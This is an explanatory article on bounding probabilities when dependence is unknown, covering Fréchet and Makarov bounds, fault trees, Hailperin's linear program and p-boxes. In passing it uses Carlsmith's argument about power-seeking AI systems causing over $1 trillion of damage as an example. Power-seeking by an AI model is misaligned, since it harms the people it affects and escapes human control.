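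The condition that the cost never falls is also necessary. *Combinatorial Prophet Inequalities* points out that the gap can be unlimited even for a simple function of two items that has diminishing returns but can fall. For events, this function corresponds to one event happening without the other. If A has a probability of 1% and B has a probability of 99%, A happens without B in 0.01% of cases under independence, but in up to 1% of cases if the dependence is unknown. "A without B" is a conjunction of A happening and B not happening, so it has the large gap of a conjunction.

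### Independence in every pair

Events can be independent in every pair without being independent as a whole, so a forecaster can't justify assuming independence by checking the events two at a time. For example, suppose 100 routes each succeed in 1% of 10,000 trials. In one trial, all 100 routes succeed. In another 9,900 trials, exactly one route succeeds, with each route succeeding alone in 99 of them. In the remaining 99 trials, none succeeds.

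Each of the 100 routes succeeds in 100 of the 10,000 trials, or 1%. Any two routes succeed together in one trial, or 0.01%, which equals 1% × 1%, so every pair is independent. At least one route succeeds in 99.01% of trials, compared with 63.4% if all 100 were fully independent. If each route's success instead represented the failure of one step in a 100-step chain, the chain would succeed 0.99% of the time, while multiplying the steps' success probabilities would give 36.6%.

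Ramachandra and Natarajan (2020), in *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence*, found the highest possible probability of at least one event when every pair of events is independent. This limit is the sum of all the probabilities minus the product of the largest probability and the sum of the others, capped at 100%. For the routes at 5%, 3%, 2% and 1%, it is 11% − 5% × 6% = 10.7%. They proved that the ordinary upper limit is at most 4/3 of this one. The ratio reaches 4/3 when one event has a probability of 50% and the probabilities of the others add up to 50%.

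They later conjectured that 4/3 is the maximum for every cost that never falls and has diminishing returns. Ramachandra and Natarajan (2026) report in *Counterexample to a conjecture on the pairwise independent correlation gap using AI* that GPT-5.5 Pro disproved this in 12 minutes from a single prompt. Its counterexample has five items that each cover some of four features. One item with a probability of 35% covers all four. Two items at 30% each cover all four between them, and so do two more at 35% each. Since 35 + 30 + 35 = 100, the items can depend on each other in such a way that exactly one of these three groups appears each time, and all four features are always covered. If every pair of items is independent instead, the average number covered is at most 2.994. The ratio is therefore about 1.336, just above 4/3.

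Ramachandra (2026), in *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence*, then proved that 4/3 is correct for four events and that the maximum approaches e/(e − 1) as the number of events grows. So for some costs, pairwise independence lowers the worst case by as large a factor as full independence ever can. But for the 100 routes above, it lowers the worst case by less than one percentage point.

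### The lower bound for three or more quantities

The n-event formulas also apply to copulas, which describe how quantities depend on each other. For a copula of n quantities,

max(0, u₁ + … + uₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ C(u₁, …, uₙ) ≤ min(u₁, …, uₙ).

The upper bound is a copula for any n, because any number of quantities can rise and fall together. With three or more quantities, the lower bound is not a copula because, as Mohammed explains, opposite dependence can't hold in every pair. If the wettest days have the shortest bus delays and the lowest temperatures, then delays and temperatures rise and fall together.

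Lux and Papapantoleon (2016), in *Improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on d-copulas and applications in model-free finance*, give a numerical example showing that the lower bound can't be the copula of three quantities. If it were, no two of the quantities could be in their lower halves at the same time. But each is in its lower half 50% of the time, so the probability that all three are in their upper halves would be 1 − 3 × ½ = −½, which is impossible.

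The formula is still best possible in a weaker sense. *Marginal and dependence uncertainty* (2017) credits Rüschendorf with proving that, for any single choice of u₁ to uₙ, some copula reaches the lower bound at that point. *Inference, Sampling, and Learning in Copula Cumulative Distribution Networks* (2013) also notes this. A different choice may require a different copula.

Each step in a chain of events has a single probability, so the chain involves only one such point and its lower limit is always reachable. A calculation with whole distributions may use many points at once. If it uses the lower bound at all of them, its bounds remain valid but may be wider than necessary. Lux and Papapantoleon caution that their own bounds on financial option prices are not, in general, the narrowest possible.

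## How are bounds computed for a fault tree?

The formulas so far apply when an outcome requires every event in a list, or when any one of them is enough. Most systems mix the two. For example, a house loses its lights if the grid and the backup generator both fail, or if the main fuse blows. Engineers draw such combinations as a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works down through its causes to basic events such as the failure of a single part.

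*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the two gates that connect the events in most trees. The event above an "and" gate happens only if all the events below it happen. The event above an "or" gate happens if at least one of them does. A fault tree is therefore a nested statement, here "(grid and generator) or fuse". Carlsmith's argument is a simple tree with a single "and" gate over six premises.

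Vesely and colleagues note that a fault tree covers only the faults that lead to its top event, and only those the analyst finds credible. Bounds calculated from the tree don't account for missing branches. If failure A changes the conditions for failure B, they also advise analysts to define the second input of an "and" gate as "B given the occurrence of A". Multiplying the probabilities of the two inputs is then correct by the chain rule.

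### Passing intervals through the gates

Suppose that in a given storm the grid fails with probability 20%, the generator with probability 10% and the fuse with probability 5%. If the dependence between these failures is unknown, the "and" gate for the grid and generator gives an interval of 0 to 10%. The "or" gate above it then combines this interval with the fuse's 5%.

An interval probability [a₁, a₂] means that the probability lies somewhere between a₁ and a₂, without making any value in between more likely than another. The Fréchet bounds for two such inputs are

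A and B: [max(0, a₁ + b₁ − 1), min(a₂, b₂)]

A or B: [max(a₁, b₁), min(1, a₂ + b₂)].

Raising the probability of an input never lowers either limit on a gate's output, so the output's lower limit comes from the inputs' lower limits and its upper limit from their upper limits. For the house, the "or" gate gives 5% to 15%. Assuming independence would give 6.9%.

The same formulas work when the analyst is unsure of a component's failure probability. If the generator's is only known to be between 5% and 15%, the house loses its lights with a probability of 5% to 20%. But for rare events, unknown dependence can matter much more than imprecise inputs. Ferson and colleagues combine one event with a probability between 0.0015 and 0.0025 and another between 0.00025 and 0.00035. Under independence, both happen with a probability between 0.000000375 and 0.000000875. If the dependence is unknown, the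 upper limit is 0.00035, 400 times as high.

Working up the tree in this way always gives valid bounds, because if the intervals entering a gate contain the true probabilities, so does the interval leaving it. If no basic event appears in more than one place, the final interval is also best possible. The events in one branch can then be rearranged without affecting those in another, so every gate can reach its limit at the same time.

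The analyst can treat dependence differently at each gate. Ferson and Sentz (2017), in *Dependence among probability boxes in fault trees*, list eight options for each gate: no assumption, independence, perfect or opposite dependence, mutual exclusion, positive or negative dependence, and a stated correlation.

### The pressure tank

Ferson and colleagues apply these methods to an example from the *Fault Tree Handbook*. A pump compresses air into a tank. When the tank is full, a pressure switch opens, which cuts power to relay K2 and stops the pump. As a backup, a timer relay cuts current to relay K1 after 60 seconds of continuous pumping and shuts the system down. The top event is that the tank ruptures during pumping.

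| Component | Failures per 100,000 demands |
|---|---|
| Pressure tank, T | 0.5 |
| Relay K2 | 3 |
| Pressure switch, S | 10 |
| Relay K1 | 3 |
| Timer relay, R | 10 |
| On-switch, S1 | 3 |

A demand is one occasion on which the system has to work. The tank ruptures if it is defective, or if K2 fails and keeps the pump running. If the pressure switch fails, the tank ruptures only if the emergency shutdown also fails, because of the on-switch, K1 or the timer. The logical expression is

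T or (K2 or (S and (S1 or (K1 or R)))).

The rows of the next table go from the innermost brackets outward, each combining one more component with the result of the row above. All figures are again per 100,000 demands.

| Gate | Independence | No assumption |
|---|---|---|
| K1 or R | 13 | 10 to 13 |
| S1 or the above | 16 | 10 to 16 |
| S and the above | 0.0016 | 0 to 10 |
| K2 or the above | 3.0016 | 3 to 13 |
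| T or the above | 3.5016 | 3 to 13.5 |

If the events are independent, the probability of a rupture is about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 28,600 demands. With no assumption about dependence at any gate, it is between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, which Ferson and colleagues round to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The upper limit is about one in 7,400.

Almost all of the widening comes from the tree's only "and" gate, which combines failure of the pressure switch with failure of the emergency shutdown. If the two fail independently, it is extremely unlikely that both fail. But if every failure of the switch coincides with a failure of the shutdown, which is possible when the dependence is unknown, the probability at this gate reaches its upper bound, more than 6,000 times the product of the two probabilities. The "or" gates add little, as is usual when the events are rare.

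Ferson and colleagues also try a mixture of assumptions. The tank's own failure is independent of everything else, K1 and the timer are perfectly dependent, and the on-switch is independent of both. The pressure switch has a correlation of 0.15, by Frank's definition, with the failure of the shutdown. Nothing is known about how K2 depends on the components that come after it in the expression. The result is [3.499, 3.504] × 10⁻⁵, so narrow that dependence may seem not to matter. (The stated inputs actually give an upper limit of about 3.501, but the difference is unimportant.)

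They then drop only the correlation of 0.15, assuming nothing about dependence at that gate, and the interval becomes [3.5, 13.5] × 10⁻⁵. Dropping the remaining assumptions too leaves the upper limit unchanged and reduces the lower limit only to 3 × 10⁻⁵, because the tank might then fail only when K2 also fails. An analyst with limited time should therefore study how the pressure switch and the shutdown fail together, and need not worry much about the other gates.

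The calculation under independence gives different priorities. Vesely and colleagues attribute 86% of the risk to K2, 14% to the tank, and less than 0.1% to any combination that involves the pressure switch. At the upper limit, those combinations account for 10 of the 13.5 ruptures per 100,000 demands, or 74%. The handbook's next example, a system of motors with three timers, covers this kind of problem. One route to failure appears to need four separate faults, but it needs only two if the three timers are identical and share a weakness.

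### The tank with uncertain components

Ferson and colleagues repeat their mixed analysis with a range for each component, such as 2.5 to 3.5 failures of K2 per 100,000 demands instead of exactly 3. The result is [2.9, 4.1] × 10⁻⁵. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, use the same ranges and get these results:

| Dependence | Ruptures per 100,000 demands |
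|---|---|
| Independence | 2.95 to 4.05 |
| Mixed | 2.95 to 6.55 |
| Unknown | 2.5 to 19.05 |

If a regulator required a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴, the system would pass under independence and under the mixed assumptions, but an analyst who assumed nothing about dependence could not tell whether it passed.

Both teams' mixed analyses use a correlation of 0.15 between the pressure switch and the shutdown, but one upper limit is 4.1 and the other is 6.55 because the teams define correlation differently. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues use the correlation of the events' indicators. At the upper ends of the ranges, this makes a joint failure of the switch and the shutdown about 800 times as likely as it is under Frank's definition.

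### Events that appear more than once

Suppose a system fails if A and B both happen, or if A and C both happen, and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6. Each "and" gate gives [0.1, 0.5]. The "or" gate then gives [0.1, 1], where the upper bound is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

But the system can't fail without A, which has a probability of only 0.5. The upper limit is too high because the calculation for the "or" gate allows for the possibility that "A and B" and "A and C" never coincide. They can both have a probability of 0.5 only if each happens whenever A does, in which case they always coincide. Rewriting the statement as "A and (B or C)" removes the repeated A. "B or C" has a probability between 0.6 and 1, so the "and" gate gives [0.1, 0.5], which is the best possible interval.

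The problem remains even if A, B and C are independent. Each "and" gate then gives 0.3, and treating the two results as independent gives 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51, which is more than the probability of A. The rewritten statement gives the correct answer, 0.42.

Engineers often introduce repeated events when they list a tree's minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. The pressure tank's tree has five: T alone, K2 alone, and the pressure switch paired with each of S1, K1 and R, so the pressure switch appears three times. The list is logically equivalent to the original expression, but applying the Fréchet bounds to it gate by gate raises the upper limit from 13.5 to 19.5 per 100,000 demands.

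Repeating a variable in a formula causes a similar problem, even when no event is repeated. Under independence, the probability of "A or B" is a + b − ab, which can also be written as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.5 and 0.7, interval arithmetic on the first version gives [0.48, 1.1], which includes impossible probabilities, because the calculation uses high values of a and b in one place and low values in another. The second version uses each variable once and gives the correct interval, [0.7, 0.88].

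If no such rewriting is available, the analyst can split the input intervals into small pieces, calculate the result for each combination of pieces, and join the results. Ferson and colleagues show that this narrows the interval towards the correct one. But splitting doesn't help with a repeated event whose probability is known exactly, as in the example with A, B and C, because there is no interval to split.

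Some repeated events can't be eliminated by rewriting the logical statement. Suppose a plant has three pumps, each with a 10% probability of failing, and it shuts down if at least two fail. If A, B and C are the pump failures, the statement for a shutdown is "(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)", and working through its gates gives an upper limit of 30%. Rewriting it as "(A and (B or C)) or (B and C)" reduces this to 20%, but B and C still appear twice, and the result is still above the true limit of 15%.

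### Hailperin's linear program

Hailperin's method, which treats the probability of each combination of events as an unknown, finds the exact limits in such cases. The three pumps have 2³ = 8 combinations of failing and working. Let x with a subscript be the probability that exactly the pumps named in the subscript fail, so that x_AB is the probability that A and B fail while C works, and x₀ is the probability that none fails. The problem is then to make

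x_AB + x_AC + x_BC + x_ABC

as large as possible, subject to

x_A + x_AB + x_AC + x_ABC = 0.1

x_B + x_AB + x_BC + x_ABC = 0.1

x_C + x_AC + x_BC + x_ABC = 0.1

x₀ + x_A + x_B + x_C + x_AB + x_AC + x_BC + x_ABC = 1,

with none of the unknowns below zero. The first three equations state that each pump fails 10% of the time. This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a sum of unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number, under constraints of the same form. Standard software can solve it.

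The maximum is 0.15, which occurs when each pair of pumps fails together 5% of the time and no pump ever fails alone. It can't be higher because the three failure probabilities add up to 0.3, so there are 0.3 pump failures per occasion on average, and each shutdown requires at least two. The minimum of the same sum is 0, which occurs when the pumps fail only one at a time. Under independence, the probability of a shutdown is 0.028.

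The inputs can be the probabilities of any logical statements about the events, not just of single events, because a statement's probability is the sum of the unknowns for the combinations in which it is true. Boros gives an example with three events, A, B and C. The probability is 1/3 that exactly two happen, 1/2 that A and B either both happen or both don't, and 5/6 that C happens or A and B both do. Solving the program shows that the probability of at most one event happening is between 1/6 and 2/3.

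Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*, describe two extensions. An interval probability replaces an equation with two inequalities. A conditional probability can also be included, because "B has a probability of 0.8 given A" means that P(A and B) − 0.8 × P(A) = 0, which is a linear constraint. Carlsmith's first two figures, 65% for premise 1 and 80% for premise 2 given premise 1, therefore put the marginal probability of premise 2 between 52% and 87%. The upper limit applies if premise 2 is always true when premise 1 is false.

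The program also detects contradictory inputs, because no set of unknowns then satisfies all the constraints. According to Hansen and colleagues, such contradictions are common when several experts each supply some of the probabilities. One remedy is a second linear program that widens the experts' intervals by the smallest amount that makes them consistent.

Independence is harder to include in the linear program. If the probabilities of A and B are exactly 0.2 and 0.3, independence only adds the constraint P(A and B) = 0.06. But if those probabilities are known only as intervals, the constraint multiplies two unknown quantities, so the program is no longer linear.

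### The cost of exact limits

The pressure tank has 64 unknowns, a system with 20 components has about a million, and one with 50 has about 10¹⁵.

A cleverer method might avoid this growth in many cases, but probably not in all. *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard* (Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra, 2026) proves that, given probabilities for single events and pairs, both the lowest and the highest possible probability of at least one event happening are NP-hard to calculate. Checking whether the given probabilities are consistent is also NP-hard, but the result holds even when they are known to be consistent, for instance because they all come from the same data.

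A small example shows why the lower limit is hard to compute. Five events, each with a probability of 20%, are arranged in a ring, and neighboring events cannot happen together. On average one event happens per trial, and at most two can happen at once, so at least one must happen in 50% of trials or more. The marginal probabilities alone would give a lower limit of only 20%. This is easy to work out for five events, but with hundreds of events and an irregular pattern of exclusions, the task becomes fractional graph coloring, which was already known to be NP-hard. Kaski and colleagues use this connection to prove their result for the lower limit.

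Common causes add a difficulty beyond unknown dependence. Ferson and colleagues note that when common causes link different branches of the tree, even calculating the probability of an ordinary top event is NP-hard.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many large problems can still be solved. The best arrangement of the three pumps used only four of the eight combinations. A linear program of this kind can always be solved using no more combinations than it has constraints. Hansen and colleagues describe column generation, which starts with a few combinations and repeatedly searches for another that would improve the answer. When no such combination exists, the answer is exact. By 1999 this technique could handle problems with several hundred logical statements.

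Stopping the search before checking every combination can make the interval too narrow, because the unchecked combinations could give more extreme results. Sampling random values from the input intervals has the same weakness. In either case, a safety assessment may understate the highest possible probability of failure.

Gate-by-gate calculation may give bounds that are wider than necessary if events are repeated, but the bounds always contain the true probability if the inputs and the assumptions at each gate are correct. The method passes through the tree once. Ferson and colleagues estimate that it takes about 4n calculations for n interval inputs, so a tree with 1,000 inputs needs about 4,000.

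Some methods fall between these two. Boros describes one that merges all combinations in which the same number of events occur, so a problem with n events has n + 1 unknowns instead of 2ⁿ. For the pumps, the four unknowns are the probabilities of zero, one, two and three failures, and the method still gives the exact limit of 15%. In other problems, merging discards information about which events overlap, so the limits may be wider than the exact ones, but never narrower.

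### Software

Miralles-Dolz and colleagues provide UncLogic.jl, an open-source package for the Julia programming language that calculates "and", "or" and other logical operations. The probabilities can be exact or intervals, and the inputs can have any correlation or range of correlations. Since the package combines events two at a time, users should remove repeated events first where they can. Ferson and Siegrist, in *Verified computation with probabilities*, also mention a commercial program and a Microsoft Excel add-in developed for NASA, both of which cover probability bounds analysis more broadly.

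The R package Pinference implements Hailperin's method. Its user guide, *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, shows how to enter known probabilities as constraints and get the lowest and highest possible values of an unknown one. In one example, a hypothesis has a probability of 70% given one piece of evidence and 80% given another. The package returns an interval from 0 to 100% for its probability given both, because the two figures don't determine what happens when both pieces of evidence occur.

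The guide also covers the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door to reveal a goat. Under the usual assumptions, the remaining door hides the car with probability 2/3. One of those assumptions is that the host has no preference between the two other doors when both hide goats. Without it, the program gives an interval from 1/2 to 1 for this probability, so switching is still at least as likely to win as staying.

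## How does probability bounds analysis deal with whole distributions?

Fault trees deal with events that either happen or don't, but many questions about risk concern amounts. For example, *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (Troffaes and Destercke, 2011) estimates how far a river might rise above a dike. Similarly, Carlsmith's fourth premise requires power-seeking AI systems to cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total. Someone with a separate estimate for each system would have to add up the damages, and the probability that the total exceeds $1 trillion depends on whether the large losses tend to coincide.

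One probability per input is not enough for such a calculation. Suppose a commuter takes a bus and then a train, and misses a meeting if the two delays total more than an hour. Each delay is over half an hour on 50% of days, and the two are independent. On 25% of days both delays are over half an hour, so the commuter misses the meeting. On another 25% neither is, so the commuter makes it. On the remaining days the result depends on the exact delays, so the probability of missing the meeting could be anything from 25% to 75%. To narrow this range, the commuter needs the whole distribution of each delay.

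### Building a p-box from a few facts

Analysts often don't know the distributions either. A p-box (probability box) is a pair of curves that bound an unknown cumulative distribution function from below and above. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) describes how to build one from a few facts, such as a range and a mean.

*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) applies these facts to the cost of an outbreak of animal disease, which is at least 5 million, at most 20 million, and 10 million on average. Let p be the probability that the cost is at most 8 million. Low costs pull the average down, so p is highest when all the low costs are exactly 8 million and all the others are 20 million. Then 8p + 20(1 − p) = 10, so the highest possible p is 10/12, or about 83%.

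For a quantity X with minimum m, maximum M and mean μ, the same reasoning gives

P(X ≤ x) ≤ (M − μ)/(M − x) when x is between m and μ

P(X ≤ x) ≥ (x − μ)/(x − m) when x is between μ and M.

The lower limit is zero below the mean, and the upper limit is 1 at or above the mean, because the cost might always be exactly 10 million. The probability that an outbreak costs at most 15 million is therefore between 50% and 100%.

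If the analyst knows the median instead of the mean, the p-box is simpler. Half of the probability lies between the minimum and the median, and the other half between the median and the maximum.

A p-box can contain distributions that contradict the facts used to build it. An outbreak cost that followed the upper curve throughout would average 5.9 million, not the specified 10 million. Each curve is still the best possible bound at every point, because some distribution with the right mean reaches the curve there or comes arbitrarily close to it.

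The p-box is also only as reliable as the facts used to build it. Ferson and colleagues warn that the ranges people estimate are usually too narrow. When people feel 98% sure that a range contains the true value, they are wrong 20% to 45% of the time. Past data can mislead too, because the largest observed value may be well below the largest possible one.

### Variability and ignorance

A p-box shows two kinds of uncertainty. Some outbreaks cost more than others, and this variability makes the curves rise gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The gap between the curves represents the analyst's ignorance of how often each cost occurs. More data can narrow the gap, but outbreak costs would still vary even if the analyst knew their distribution exactly.

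Treating ignorance as variability can make a result look much safer than it is. Suppose the commuter knows only that each delay is between 0 and 1 hour. If the commuter assumes that both delays are independent and spread evenly over that range, the probability of a total above 1.9 hours is 0.5%. But given what the commuter knows, both delays could be a full hour every day, which would make the probability 100%.

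### Kolmogorov's problem

Now suppose the commuter knows both distributions exactly, but not how the delays depend on each other. Andrey Kolmogorov asked how the marginal distributions of two variables limit the distribution of their sum. Makarov published a solution in 1981, which *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum* (2011) calls cumbersome. Rüschendorf found one independently in 1982, and Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer gave a more elegant proof using copulas in 1987.

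The limits follow from the two-event bounds. Let F and G be the distribution functions of the bus delay X and the train delay Y, and split a total z into x and y. If the bus delay is at most x and the train delay is at most y, the total is at most z. The probability that both conditions hold is at least F(x) + G(y) − 1. The total can be at most z only if the bus delay is at most x or the train delay is at most y, since otherwise the two would add up to more than z. The probability that at least one of these conditions holds is at most F(x) + G(y).

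Both statements are true however one divides z, so the commuter can use the division that gives the tightest limit:

sup max(0, F(x) + G(y) − 1) ≤ P(X + Y ≤ z) ≤ inf min(1, F(x) + G(y)).

Here sup and inf are the largest and smallest values over all x and y that add up to z, or the limits the values approach if there is no largest or smallest. Mathematicians often call the two sides the Makarov bounds.

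If each delay is spread evenly between 0 and 1 hour, F(x) = x and G(y) = y within that range, so F(x) + G(y) is z. The probability that the total is at most z is therefore between max(0, z − 1) and min(1, z).

| Total delay | Makarov bounds | Independence | Perfect dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5 hours | 0 to 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| At most 1 hour | 0 to 100% | 50% | 50% |
| At most 1.5 hours | 50% to 100% | 87.5% | 75% |

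The two distributions place no limit on the probability that the total delay is at most one hour. It is 100% if the train delay always equals one hour minus the bus delay. An analyst who tried only independence and perfect dependence would get 50% both times, and might wrongly conclude that dependence doesn't matter.

The probability that the total delay is at most one hour is close to zero if the two delays add up to 1.01 hours whenever the bus delay is above 0.01 hours, and to 0.01 hours otherwise. Both delays are still spread evenly between 0 and 1 hour, but their total is at most one hour on only 1% of days. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number, and 1.01 with one plus that number, brings the probability as close to zero as one likes. It can't be exactly zero, because the average total is one hour whatever the dependence, and a total that always exceeded one hour would have a higher average.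 Zhang and Richardson (2024), in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables*, prove that the lower bound is always best possible, meaning that some dependence comes as close to it as one likes, even when none reaches it exactly.

Totals of 1.00 and 1.01 hours hardly differ in practice, so the result for 1.5 hours is more important. The probability that the total exceeds 1.5 hours is 12.5% under independence and 25% under perfect dependence, but it can be as high as 50%. It reaches 50%, or very nearly, if both delays are over half an hour on the same days and, on those days, longer bus delays come with shorter train delays, so that the total is always just over 1.5 hours.

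Perfect dependence is therefore not the worst case for a large total. The same is true of normal distributions (bell curves), for which *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum* gives formulas. If two normally distributed measurement errors each have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the probability that their sum exceeds 4 is 0.23% under independence and 2.3% under perfect dependence, but the upper limit is about 4.6%.

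The Makarov bounds also include the two-event bounds as a special case. In an example from Zhang and Richardson, one quantity equals 1 with a probability of 50%, another equals 1 with a probability of 40%, and each is otherwise 0. Their sum is at most 1 with a probability of at least 60%, so two events with these probabilities both happen at most 40% of the time.

### Other operations and more quantities

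Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer extended the result to any continuous operation whose output never falls when an input rises, such as multiplying positive quantities. In 1990 Williamson and Downs added subtraction and division, and gave algorithms for all four operations. They also extended the formulas to p-boxes. For a sum, the formula for the lower limit uses the inputs' lower curves, and the formula for the upper limit uses their upper curves.

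Zhang and Richardson later found that the lower bound for a difference was looser than necessary when the distributions have jumps. This affects medical statistics, where researchers use these bounds to estimate how much a treatment changes individual patients' outcomes. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) extends the Makarov bounds to marginal distributions that may be inaccurate.

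With three or more quantities, applying the formula repeatedly gives valid limits, but they may be wider than necessary. Suppose the commuter adds a third delay, also spread evenly between 0 and 1 hour. The formula allows the total to be at most one hour on 100% of days, which is impossible because the total averages 1.5 hours. The true limit is two thirds of days. Suppose the total is at most one hour on a fraction p of days. Each delay averages at least p/2 hours on those days, because p/2 is its average over the fraction p of days when it is shortest. The total therefore averages at least 3p/2 hours on those days, and this can't exceed one hour, so p is at most 2/3.

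In some calculations, dependence makes no difference. If the commuter knows the distribution of the bus delay but only that the train delay is between 0 and 1 hour, the total lies between the bus delay and the bus delay plus an hour. These bounds are the best possible whatever the dependence. Ferson and colleagues note that the same is true of many calculations in which one input is only a range. Dependence can still matter when the range is for the probability of an event, as with Carlsmith's low and high figures for each premise.

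### Calculating with slices

Many models are too complicated for these formulas. Analysts can instead cut the distributions into slices and work through five steps:

1. Cut the probability scale of each p-box, from 0 to 1, into slices. The height of a slice is its probability. Its range of values starts where the upper curve reaches the bottom of the slice and ends where the lower curve reaches the top.
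2. Pair every slice of one input with every slice of the other.
3. Find the lowest and highest output that each pair allows.
4. Assign a probability to each pair.
5. For any output value z, add up the probabilities of the pairs whose whole range is at or below z. This gives the lower curve at z. For the upper curve, also include the pairs whose range is only partly at or below z.

Only the fourth step depends on how the inputs are related. The table shows an example from Ferson and colleagues, with the numbers treated as minutes of delay. The bus delay has three slices, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the train delay has two slices of 50% each.

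| Bus | Train | Total | Independence | Copula | Unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 2 to 4 | 3 to 10 | 12.5% | 21.1% | 0 to 25% |
| 1 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 4 to 11 | 12.5% | 3.9% | 0 to 25% |
| 5 to 9 | 2 to 4 | 7 to 13 | 25% | 25% | 0 to 50% |
| 5 to 9 | 3 to 5 | 8 to 14 | 25% | 25% | 0 to 50% |
| 7 to 10 | 2 to 4 | 9 to 14 | 12.5% | 3.9% | 0 to 25% |
| 7 to 10 | 3 to 5 | 10 to 15 | 12.5% | 21.1% | 0 to 25% |

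The copula in the table has a rank correlation of 0.6, and subtraction gives the probability of a single pair. For the third row, there is a 46.1% probability that the bus delay is in its lowest 75% and the train delay is in its lowest 50%. Subtracting the 21.1% probability that the bus delay is in its lowest 25% and the train delay is in its lowest 50% leaves 25% for the pair.

If the dependence is unknown, the two-event bounds limit each pair's probability separately. But the upper limits in the last column add up to 200%, so the probabilities can't all reach them at once. Two linear programs like Hailperin's, with each slice's probability as a constraint, find the lowest and highest probability that the total delay is at most z. Ferson and colleagues credit this approach to Berleant and Goodman-Strauss (1998).

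In this example, the total can exceed 14 minutes only in the last row. The probability of such a delay is at most 12.5% under independence, 21.1% with the copula, and 25% if the dependence is unknown.

Cutting a smooth distribution into a few slices widens the result. If the two delays are independent and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1 hour, the probability that they total at most one hour is exactly 50%. Ten slices per delay give bounds of 45% and 64%, and 100 slices give 49.5% and 51.5%. But with two inputs, 100 slices per input produce 10,000 pairs, so software usually merges these into about 100 slices before the next operation.

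A quantity that appears more than once in a formula causes problems, as a repeated event does in a fault tree. For example, X − X is always zero, but a program that treats the two Xs as independent spreads the result over a range of values. The resulting p-box may not contain the true distribution.

### Why varying the correlation is not enough

Many analysts use Monte Carlo simulation instead, drawing random values for the inputs thousands of times and recording the outputs. If they don't know how the inputs depend on each other, they may repeat the simulation with different correlations and report the range of results.

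This range can be much too narrow. Simulations often use the normal copula, which has the dependence pattern of two quantities that jointly follow a bell curve. For the bus and train, it puts the probability that the total exceeds 1.5 hours at no more than 25%, whatever the correlation, but the true limit is 50%. The arrangement that produces the 50% limit has a correlation between 0.5 and 0.75, depending on how the short delays are paired, so a simulation could include the right correlation and still miss that limit.

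That arrangement may look contrived, and an analyst may have good reasons to rule it out, but those reasons come from knowledge beyond the two marginal distributions. Engineers also create unusual patterns on purpose. Ferson and colleagues describe a safety release that activates when two variables become extreme together, so either variable can be large, but not both at once. A single correlation doesn't describe this pattern well.

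Another test measured how much knowing the correlation between two numbers narrows the bounds on their sum. Each was a whole number equally likely to be anything from 1 to 25. When the correlation was known to be exactly zero, the bounds were almost as wide as when nothing was known about the dependence, and for the most extreme totals they were just as wide. A correlation of 0.5 narrowed the bounds only slightly more. Correlation is of little help with extreme totals because it averages over the whole pattern of dependence, and the probability of an extreme total depends on one part of that pattern.

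A more cautious simulation gives the same rank to all inputs that raise the output and the opposite rank to those that lower it. In an example with four inputs, this raised the average output from 3.1 to 4.9 and more than doubled the value that the output exceeds 10% of the time. Ferson and colleagues recommend this method for practical work but reject the suggestion that it gives an upper bound. For the bus and train, for example, it amounts to perfect dependence and gives 25% instead of 50%. Simulations of this kind can show that dependence matters, but it may still matter when they show no effect.

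### A herd inspection under eleven assumptions

Iskandar applies the slicing method to Troffaes and Gosling's model of animal imports. An inspector tests some animals in a herd before allowing it into the country. The authorities destroy the herd if the tests detect a diseased animal, but an outbreak may follow if the tests miss one. The model calculates the expected loss from these outcomes and from the cost of testing.

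The model has four uncertain inputs. The outbreak cost described above and the probability that an animal is infected are p-boxes. The infection probability is between 0.02% and 0.32%, with a median of 0.16%. The test's sensitivity (how often it detects a diseased animal) and specificity (how often it clears a healthy one) have exact distributions, with averages of 85% and 90% respectively.

Iskandar compares eleven assumptions about how these inputs depend on each other. This table shows six of them.

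| Assumption | Upper limit for the median loss | Probability of a loss above 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 2.91 million | 0 to 47.7% |
| Infection and outbreak cost: unknown dependence | 3.02 million | 0 to 50.2% |
| Sensitivity and specificity: normal copula | 2.91 million | 0 to 47.5% |
| Sensitivity and specificity: unknown dependence | 2.94 million | 0 to 47.5% |
| Sensitivity and specificity: normal copula; unknown dependence between the two pairs of inputs | 3.08 million | 0 to 52.5% |
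| Normal copulas throughout | 2.91 million | 0 to 47.7% |

The widest interval, 0 to 52.5%, covers the possibility that the test is least accurate when infection is common and outbreaks are expensive. The fairest comparison is with the third row, which differs only in assuming that the two pairs are independent. Dropping that assumption raises the upper limit by five percentage points.

Iskandar concludes that dependence materially affected the results, but most of the width comes from not knowing the distributions of infection and outbreak cost, since the interval already runs from 0 to 47.7% when everything is independent. Better data on those two inputs would probably help this model more than a study of dependence. In the pressure tank example, by contrast, one unknown dependence accounted for nearly all of the widening. Ordinary simulations with a single distribution for each input gave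 a median loss of about 1.4 million under every assumption, while the p-boxes allow anything from 0.3 million to about 3 million.

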